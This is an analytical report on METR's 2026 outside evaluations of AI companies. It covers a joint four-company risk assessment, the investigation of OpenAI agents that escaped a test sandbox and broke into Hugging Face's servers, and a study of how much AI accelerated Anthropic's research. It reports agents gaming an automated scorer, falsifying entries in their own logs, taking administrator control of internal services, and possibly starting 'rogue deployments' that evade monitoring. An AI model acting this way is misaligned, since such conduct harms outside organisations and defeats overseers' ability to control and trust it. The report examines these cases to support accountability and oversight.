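METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, and Wiblin says the intended interval is six months. A fixed period lets the evaluator avoid the kind of rush METR faced before the release of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It also makes companies easier to compare, because if METR had assessed one company in February and another in June, it could have mistaken four months of general progress for a difference between them.

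Companies that know the assessment period in advance could take advantage of it, for instance by waiting until it ends to give staff a riskier model. METR also published about nine weeks after the period closed. That delay matters little for a description of the industry, but it is probably too long to influence how a company used the models METR had tested.

### From private reports to a public one

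METR signed a pilot agreement with each company. The process had no established template, and METR credited staff at all four companies with substantial work on the details. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including raw chain of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its AI was improving.

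METR combined this with its own tests and public documents. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) lists six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenge tasks. METR also collected 44 incidents in which agents overstepped their instructions or deceived people. Some came from published system cards, some from METR's own tests, and some from private reports by the companies.

METR wrote that this breadth of evidence let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. It still had to take some things on trust. For example, its case that companies could monitor their models by reading the chain of thought relied partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible.

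METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before planned publication, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy. After they commented, METR made minor edits to improve accuracy and add information.

No company had the right to approve the public report. METR called this "a meaningful improvement" on earlier agreements that had required it to submit certain reports for approval. The companies controlled which of their facts appeared, but not what METR concluded from them. The joint format may have helped METR avoid an approval requirement, because a veto would have let one company suppress findings about the other three.

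The companies still had considerable influence over the details. They could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged that it had not flagged the redaction of some interesting supporting details. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. This is ordinary editing, but METR mentioned it while explaining how its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement, so readers may reasonably wonder whether it held flattering claims to the same standard.

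METR concluded that agents inside the companies in February and March could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected the danger to grow substantially within months.

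### How far the companies can be compared

All four companies nominally met the same request for models, reasoning and internal information, but METR had an additional source on Anthropic. Its researcher David Rein spent three weeks attacking the company's monitoring system, in work that an Anthropic employee had initiated separately. METR included his findings alongside the information Anthropic supplied for the joint assessment, so the report describes weaknesses at Anthropic in detail. Wiblin warns against concluding that Anthropic was less secure than the others, because it was the first to invite an outsider to test its systems in this way.

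The report names companies in some places. Secure AI Now quotes three of them on how much their staff rely on AI. Anthropic reported that AI wrote "a large percentage" of its code, Google that "almost all work that involves writing code" used AI assistance, and OpenAI that such assistance was "embedded" in daily research and development. These answers do not measure the same thing. A programmer who writes most of a file and asks a model to check it has used AI assistance, but the model has written little of the code. OpenAI's answer gives no quantity. To rank the companies, METR would have needed them to report the same measure, such as the share of new code that AI wrote during the four weeks.

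Some incidents have also been reported with the company named. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* describes one involving an internal OpenAI model and another involving an Anthropic agent. Comparing companies by their number of incidents would be misleading, though, because a company that searches harder for misbehaviour and reports it more openly would have a higher count.

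METR deliberately avoided inviting prominent comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. Wiblin did compare them on who can access a model's weights. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access, that Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and that Meta had no such protection as far as he knew. A joint assessment could establish such differences more reliably than a journalist can, because one evaluator could ask every company the same question and request evidence.

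Leaving comparisons out also makes it harder for companies to learn from one another. Cotra, who led the joint assessment with her METR colleague Hjalmar Wijk, later argued in her own name that developers learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. She found that these documents rarely give enough detail for another company to copy a method and test it. Similarly, a company can learn about a problem from an anonymised finding, but not which competitor has a solution.

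The joint process produced one comparison that would have been hard to support with separate reviews. METR examined four companies over the same period and reached the same broad conclusion about all of them. Because the other three had given METR their own models and records, they could not easily treat the problem as a fault in Anthropic's systems, as they could have if METR had reported only on Anthropic.

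### What followed

The clearest examples of repairs came from Rein's work at Anthropic. He reported that the company had fixed one of the weaknesses within a day of its discovery, and Wiblin said that Anthropic was patching others as they were found. These repairs show that an outsider's findings can lead to prompt changes, but they are weak evidence about the joint process because Rein's exercise had begun separately.

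Secure AI Now drew on the report to ask Congress to require regular assessments of whole companies, because the bills then under consideration focused on testing models before public release. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, METR called for companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* cites the 44 incidents as evidence that the attack was not an isolated case.

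In May, METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026, which Wiblin expected to include "any companies willing to participate". By 20 November, METR had listed only one further risk assessment, which ran from August to October and covered Anthropic alone. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, reported METR's latest capability results, but for public models. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI had signed an agreement with METR and three other assessors four days earlier. METR was therefore still working with at least two of the original four companies, but separately.

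METR may have had good reasons to examine one company instead of repeating the joint assessment. It had investigated the Hugging Face attack over the summer, and its staff could examine one company more closely by working inside it. But without a second joint assessment, nobody can compare the four companies' position in the autumn with that in the spring. METR had predicted that within months agents would become better able to sustain a rogue deployment, and a second assessment would have been the most direct way to check. Anthropic's results cannot show whether the other three companies had strengthened their monitoring quickly enough to keep up with the agents.

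METR's freedom to publish did not carry over to its next reports either.

| METR report in 2026 | Companies | Their control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Each could withhold its own non-public information, but none could block the report |
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment chapter, October | Anthropic | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it |
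| Assessment of research acceleration, November | Anthropic | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |

The table shows that METR had to settle publication rights separately for each piece of work, even with companies that had recently accepted a report they could not veto. It does not show that the terms steadily worsened, because Jurkovic and colleagues had begun the October review under older terms. The November terms were better than those of the joint assessment in one respect, because METR had an explicit right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

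### The option to leave

The companies agreed in advance that they would not have a veto, but they did not commit to finishing the process. Until a company had approved some of its non-public information for the public report, it could withdraw without its participation becoming public. Since METR prepared the private reports before that approval, a company could have read METR's findings about itself and then left.

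Companies had the right to leave the joint assessment silently, so it is hard for an outsider to tell whether any did. If six companies had started and two had withdrawn after reading harsh private reports, the published list would still have contained four names. METR's website names Amazon as a past partner in piloting risk assessments but does not describe that work. It may have been entirely separate, and there is no evidence that Amazon withdrew from the joint assessment.

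This kind of selection affects METR's two findings differently. If companies with something to hide were more likely to leave or refuse, the four that remained were probably safer than average. In that case, METR's finding that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment even at those four is more worrying for the rest of the industry. The reassuring finding, that agents could not sustain a large one, is harder to extend to other companies, because a developer with weaker monitoring might take longer to notice such a deployment or lack the means to shut it down.

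Allowing silent exit was probably reasonable for a first attempt. METR offered it partly to protect its working relationships, and four competitors might not have shared unreleased models and internal records with the same evaluator without some way to withdraw. But Secure AI Now is right that the option weakens accountability, and METR itself wrote that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

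Congress could remove the option to withdraw by requiring companies to take part, as Secure AI Now proposes. A voluntary process could also discourage withdrawal if METR named the participants before the work began, because the public would then see that a company had left even if it gave no reason. Naming participants early might deter cautious companies from joining, and readers would know who had refused only if METR also published the list of companies it had invited.

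## Investigations after AI agents broke into outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI gave several models a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents found ways around both restrictions, and between 11 and 13 July about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and copied private data. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call it the first publicly verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems by themselves from start to finish. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

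### A two-day visit that became six

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research for an outside analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They agreed terms on 29 July, and OpenAI (2026) publicly named both organisations that day. Cotra and Wijk, who had led METR's joint assessment of four companies, did the analysis with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked as a contractor to METR. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, at the same time as OpenAI's own report.

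The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions. Six concerned which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the behaviour, and set the dates the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned repairs would work. The agreed dates also excluded earlier and later activity. Agents had been using improvised message boards during training since May, and they went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

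The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems, so they depended on records that staff collected for them. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. On the first visit, which was meant to be the only one, OpenAI gave them about 80 selected transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They asked for more and received another 200 or so, and a full copy of the main message board, which arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

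OpenAI invited the investigators back on 5 August. By then METR had proposed a broader set of records, but OpenAI preferred to proceed with the existing ones and have the report describe the gaps, because collecting the rest would take much longer. On this second visit, the investigators measured the gaps by drawing 100 random messages from the board and searching their transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

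OpenAI then assembled a much fuller set of transcripts and invited the team back for two more days in mid-August. With about 1,300 transcripts in total, the investigators could trace 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They learned only on this last visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they would have reported on a minority of the evidence and missed the falsification. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the work, but it had no obligation to do so.

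METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long, too much for three people to read. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. Other copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, so METR was partly relying on a model under investigation to analyze the evidence. It found that Sol often favored the agent whose transcript it was reading and made errors that went unnoticed for some time. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied but could not rule it out. Using another developer's model would have reduced this problem, but OpenAI would probably have had to let a competitor's system read its confidential transcripts.

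OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR could still describe the scope and terms in general. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text.

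METR also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. It stood by its findings, but acknowledged that while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, it was aware that a difficult experience might discourage developers from inviting investigators again.

### Where the two reports differ

In its technical report, OpenAI mainly described agents trying to cheat by finding or stealing solutions to their tasks, whereas METR concluded that most agents were trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. Many had already obtained the correct answer through a shortcut, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this.

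METR based this partly on 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An analysis agent judged that about 60% were focused mainly on the scorer and about 30% on finding solutions or other agents' records. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, but OpenAI's shorter account from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), supports its reading. That account describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right answer. The distinction matters for prevention because hiding the answers more securely would not stop an agent that already has one and is trying to fool the scorer.

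The two accounts are harder to reconcile on tampering. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it received contained false entries, in which an agent had recorded a result for a command that never ran. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI may have been referring to a different set of logs, but METR had assumed that any scorer checking the agents' conduct would use similar transcripts. Neither report addresses the discrepancy. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking OpenAI's claims was outside its scope.

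On some points, the outside review mostly added detail. Both OpenAI and METR found little evidence that the agents had tried to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks. METR also searched for agents that considered warning a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises OpenAI's technical report for including almost no verbatim reasoning from the models. OpenAI's shorter account quotes some, but METR's report gives outsiders much more material to form their own view of the agents' motives.

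Of the two reports, only OpenAI's covers the company's own mistakes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with them. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

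OpenAI was fairly candid in publishing this sequence of events. But METR could not ask why the staff who saw the early signs had not reached the people who could have stopped the tests. It also could not check OpenAI's claim that its newer monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI did have outside security help from CrowdStrike, which was retained to assist its lawyers.

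The investigation came too late to influence OpenAI's first response. The company had stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, four days before it agreed terms with METR. OpenAI wrote that METR and Redwood's work informed its analysis, but METR had no role in judging the repairs that OpenAI announced in August.

### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests, and the company eventually disclosed four such incidents. It first explained the behaviour in July, based on the models' written chain of thought. In September it corrected that explanation and accepted that the models' statements had not justified such strong claims, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. This time Anthropic reran the models from points in the original transcripts, questioned them in other settings and analysed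 their internal activity. One cause it identified was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when doing so could cause harm.

Anthropic's correction is also a reason to be cautious about METR's findings on the agents' motives at OpenAI, which rest largely on what the agents wrote. METR could not run similar experiments on the main model there because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The counts of agents and messages are less affected.

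On 9 September METR announced its own inquiry into Anthropic's incidents. It promised to publish reports, along with the terms governing its access and Anthropic's redactions. The terms would show readers which questions Anthropic had excluded and what it could remove. On 23 November, the list of updates on METR's website included no report from this inquiry. The list also omits the Hugging Face report, so METR may have published something without listing it there.

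### What to settle before an incident

The day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a note on how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. As The Decoder summarised it, investigators should first establish what happened, including which safeguards were active and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They should then look for the root cause, for instance by tracing the behaviour to particular training runs, and judge whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address it. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thought a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

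The Hugging Face investigation was the narrower kind, and it answered most of the first group of questions but none of the second. Some of its difficulties came from the size of the incident, but OpenAI and an evaluator could have reduced several of them with an earlier agreement.

| What the parties could agree beforehand | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| A trigger based on what agents do, even if nobody outside is harmed | Agents first gained administrator access to an OpenAI service on 26 June, 15 days before the attack |
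| A named investigator with a signed contract | The parties agreed terms nine days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack |
| Complete, timed records stored where agents cannot change them | The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, and agents may have been able to edit the message board before OpenAI copied it |
| A secured copy of the model for experiments | METR could not run the main model |
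| A right to extend the dates and request more records | METR needed an invitation for each return visit |

Preserving records is probably the most urgent of these, because nobody can negotiate access to evidence that no longer exists. METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the message board, but could not rule it out. In October, METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security, since AI systems have begun to cover up evidence.

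Keeping a copy of the model available to investigators is harder, because after a break-in a company has good reason to shut the model down and restrict who can reach it, as OpenAI did. An agreement could require the developer to keep one copy in an isolated environment and let the investigator propose experiments for its own staff to run.

The trigger for a review also has to be chosen carefully. One that depended on harm to an outsider would not have started a review in June or early July, when it might still have delayed the tests. OpenAI now plans to define which kinds of agent behaviour its staff must escalate and who can order a pause. None of the four parts of this new protocol gives an outside investigator a role, although OpenAI could easily use the same triggers to notify one.

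Naming an investigator in advance saves time but may create a conflict of interest if the investigator also tested the model. METR had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, and two weeks later agents running on that model joined the attack. An evaluator in that position might be slow to ask whether its own tests should have revealed the danger. The United States avoids this conflict in aviation by having one agency certify aircraft and another, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigate crashes. AI developers could name an investigator that had not tested the model, though few organisations could do the work. Evaluators already working inside the company, as some were at Anthropic and OpenAI by November, could start sooner but would have the same conflict.

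### Inquiries that a company cannot decline

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticized OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence comparable to the NTSB's, or else a law requiring companies to submit to an inquiry after a serious enough incident.

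Existing law can already force companies to disclose some information. An official confirmed to Reuters in September that the US Federal Trade Commission, which can demand documents and testimony, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. California has sued OpenAI, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, although courts may seal some of them. Australia's parliament has held a hearing, where legislators can question a company in public but cannot realistically work through a thousand transcripts.

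These bodies generally have less technical expertise than METR, and their inquiries can last for years. Fear of legal consequences may also make staff less forthcoming than METR found OpenAI's researchers to be. Officials can draw on an invited investigation, as the US Senate did when METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony about the incident on 30 September. They can also examine questions that the invited investigators had to leave out, such as why OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July.

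## METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic

While Cotra and Wijk were finishing the Hugging Face investigation in August 2026, some of their METR colleagues began a longer study at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, they tried to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was concerned that if AI greatly accelerates AI development, extreme and risky abilities could emerge suddenly, leaving companies and governments less time to prepare for each new model. Outsiders struggle to measure this acceleration because most of the research happens inside a few companies.

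### An invitation to answer one question

Anthropic invited METR to do the study, so the study depended on management's willingness to be examined. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that the process began earlier in the year because Anthropic expected its progress to keep accelerating. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement in full. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August risk report, but it had not done so when Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discussed the report that month.

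It is unclear what result Anthropic would have considered bad. METR published its findings on 5 November, weeks before Anthropic's planned initial public offering. The finding that Anthropic's research has doubled in speed is a warning about safety, but it could also appeal to investors. There is no sign that the offering influenced the study's terms. Still, Anthropic had less to fear from this finding than from evidence that, for example, its monitoring did not work.

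METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to limit further gains. Anthropic provided most of the data METR requested, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR's account of its access. METR saw benchmark scores for internal models, along with sample tasks and how much the agents had spent on them. It also saw historical figures on training efficiency, computing power use, staff numbers, and how much code the company and some of its research teams produced. Finally, it read internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done autonomously.

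METR interviewed about 15 key Anthropic employees. METR and Anthropic had agreed beforehand on a broad range of topics, which excluded particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic also refused to provide relevant data because it considered the data too sensitive.

METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, whom it believed to be the company's leading experts on measuring this acceleration. They met METR frequently, collected data, ran analyses and commented on the work. Few outsiders could have made sense of so much internal material in 11 weeks without this help, but it also meant that employees of the company under review were teaching METR how to interpret the evidence. As in its other risk assessments, METR took no fee, though Anthropic has given it model access and tokens.

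### How METR reached "twice as fast"

METR's main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index developed by the research institute Epoch AI. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so it can track progress after models have mastered the older tests. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

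Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. News stories quote both this range, which expresses METR's overall judgement, and a narrower one that applies only to growth in the index. Some disagreement remained within the team, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports.

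Anthropic's system cards had given lower figures than METR's estimate of 1.9, with at least 1.5 in the card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. Infobae explains that METR's estimate was higher than the Haiku 5.5 figure because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

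Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The scores of internal models make that argument much harder to defend. An evaluator who tested only released models might therefore have missed a lasting change in the rate of progress.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

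Showing why progress sped up is harder than showing that it did. METR was confident that Anthropic's training compute had not simply started growing faster. Research advances tend to get harder to find, so METR would have expected a marked acceleration to require an unusually large increase in something other than compute. AI assistance is an obvious candidate, but METR also had to consider other changes in how Anthropic did research.

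METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although Infobae notes that METR considered this number very uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, that share would mean AI raised it to 1.8 times the earlier rate. METR thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution had grown since.

Staff told METR that most of the benefit came from AI helping researchers, not from AI working on its own. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

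Employees gave much higher estimates of AI's effect on their own work. The Indian Express reported that in informal Slack polls and interviews, users of the most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and because individual gains do not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

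Both numbers could be right. Suppose, for example, that half the work needed to produce a better model becomes 12 times faster, while the other half, such as waiting for training runs to finish, takes as long as before. The whole project would then take 54% of the original time, so it would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

In May, METR had criticised Anthropic for basing a reassuring conclusion on a staff survey. METR was consistent in giving the Slack polls little weight, even though they supported its own conclusion.

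### Where the estimate could be wrong

The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and models may have improved less at vaguer work. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make recent growth look larger by comparison. If the normal earlier rate was 20% higher than the measured one, the same recent growth would be a speed-up of about 1.6 times instead of 1.9. But METR could also have underestimated the change, because some growth rates appeared to have risen again recently and the index had at times understated the growth in models' real-world effects.

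Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A finding that contradicts reviewers' expectations is somewhat more convincing than one that confirms them, although METR could have overcorrected after seeing so much striking internal data at once.

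METR's forecast is less certain than its measurement. METR found no evidence that a lack of data, computing power or new algorithmic ideas would significantly hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of these possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. METR saw a significant risk that progress would accelerate further. Mowshowitz writes that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. For that to happen, AI would have to move quickly from assisting researchers to replacing them, which METR had not observed.

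### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the public version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It removed the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out, so readers cannot examine the evidence behind the least certain part of METR's forecast. It also removed the detailed description of the data METR had seen, leaving only a summary. KSL reports that the redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

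METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers where many of the gaps are, but METR found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. The redactions were made under an agreement specific to this study. A separate agreement gives METR's embedded staff at Anthropic more freedom to publish.

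METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, given the importance of the questions. It also said that the report did not meet METR's aim of making the evidence about risk transparent, and that outsiders would find it hard to reconcile the hidden evidence with what they knew from other sources.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the unpublished case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. He may be right, since METR said that some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions were redacted. But much of that evidence was ambiguous, and METR's staff still disagreed after seeing it, so the redacted material might also contain some of the best reasons to doubt the acceleration.

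McCandlish accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and made METR's work harder to check. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, he wrote that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still assessing the pros and cons. He also stressed that METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions.

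His safety argument is persuasive for removing a specific training method that a competitor could copy. It is weaker for removing a more precise estimate of Anthropic's overall pace, which would do little to help a rival match that pace. Some detailed estimates might still reveal methods if they showed which stages of training had improved most. Commercial and safety reasons favour removing much of the same material, so readers cannot tell which passages Anthropic would have published if it had no competitors.

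Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the study could not have been done otherwise. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he wants legislators to see the full report. If they kept it confidential, they could examine the evidence without passing it to other developers. They would probably need expert help to interpret it, since METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how the different pieces of evidence fit together.

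### The public and private versions of one claim

On 5 November, METR also published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. The review was part of the larger study, so METR could compare the public section with a private version and with extensive internal data.

In the public version, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it merged into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic also said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor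 of 2 overall".

METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe the result as roughly two than as less than two. KSL reports that METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

Anthropic's best estimate was below two in both versions, so its public claim did not contradict its private one. But someone reading only the public version could reasonably have assumed the company was comfortably below two. The private sentence about plausibly exceeding two reveals no research method, so McCandlish's worry about giving competitors a roadmap would not explain leaving it out. METR could identify this problem only because it had read both versions.

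The various figures for Anthropic's acceleration are easy to confuse because most of them are close to two.

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 | AI's effect on the speed of Anthropic's research, in the public August report |
| Just below 2, plausibly more | The same effect, in the private version |
| 1.97 | METR's calculation from one of Anthropic's indicators in the private version |
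| 1.9 | Growth in index scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
| About 2 | METR's judgement of Anthropic's pace in October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
| About 12 | Employees' average estimate of how much more productive AI makes them |

In its August report, Anthropic compared the pace of its research with the pace it would have without AI. METR's main estimate compares Anthropic's present pace with an earlier one, when staff already had some help from AI. The two comparisons could give different results. If discoveries are getting harder to make, Anthropic's pace without AI might now be slower than its earlier pace, and AI could be more than doubling the speed of research even though the index is rising only 1.9 times as fast as before. But causes unrelated to AI may explain part of the rise. METR's estimate of 1.9 therefore does not by itself show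 that Anthropic was wrong to say "less than two" in August.

### A threshold that Anthropic may have crossed

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low for the models covered by the August report, which ran to 15 July. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by that date. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the risk becomes high.

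According to rud.is, Anthropic itself rated the risk as low "with noticeably less conviction" than in February because its models had outgrown its best task-based tests. When tests no longer separate a safe level of ability from a dangerous one, a developer has to rely more on estimates of how much AI is speeding up its research, so errors in those estimates matter more.

Cotra went further than METR's review. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, she wrote that, based on her colleagues' study and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. She used evidence up to October, whereas the review considered the position in July.

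Anthropic still decides whether to declare a threshold crossed. A declaration would not automatically stop its research, because the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally when it rewrote the policy in February. McCandlish, who has a role in approving the risk reports, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. But in his 5 November statement he did not say whether he thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

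He said instead that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, covering the speed of its progress and where it stood against its policy, and to announce steps to strengthen its safety and security practices. To resolve the disagreement, Anthropic would need to explain which comparison it uses to judge acceleration and publish its full range of estimates, including the chance that it has already passed a twofold acceleration.

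METR's reassuring conclusion also extends only to 15 July. By the time METR published its review 16 weeks later, Anthropic had finished training at least two more models. If the company is now progressing twice as fast as before, it would have made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it once made in 32. METR published the larger study only a week after finishing it, so a faster write-up would have saved little time. To judge the risk from the newer models, METR would have had to assess them directly instead of reviewing Anthropic's report on earlier ones.

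## Anthropic's three tiers of evaluator access

On 12 September 2026, a month after METR began studying the pace of Anthropic's research, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators a broader and more lasting role. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable so that safety work can keep up. Most of Amodei's plan depends on agreement between companies or governments, but Anthropic could take the first step alone, and he committed the company to it immediately. Anthropic would give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access".

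### What Amodei promised

Amodei wanted these evaluators to check whether Anthropic follows its own safety practices and commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess both the company's finished models and how it trains them. METR's earlier reviews had mostly started from a finished model or a written report.

According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he also said evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, with permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessment teams. They could approach employees directly and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

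Amodei's reason was that Anthropic's own disclosures are selective. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes his admission that although the company's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

Infobae objects that letting others check what Anthropic does is not the same as slowing down. Amodei would probably agree, since he presents the evaluators as a way to verify any limits on progress that companies later accept. But a promise has to be precise before anyone can verify it. Cotra argued two weeks later that developers' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove. She thought outside investigators should focus on producing new evidence by forming hypotheses about risk and finding ways to test them. Evaluators would need to choose their own questions to do that,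 which a mandate to check existing commitments might not allow.

The essay left some practical matters open, including how many evaluators would come and who would decide what counted as sensitive.

### The agreement with Accenture

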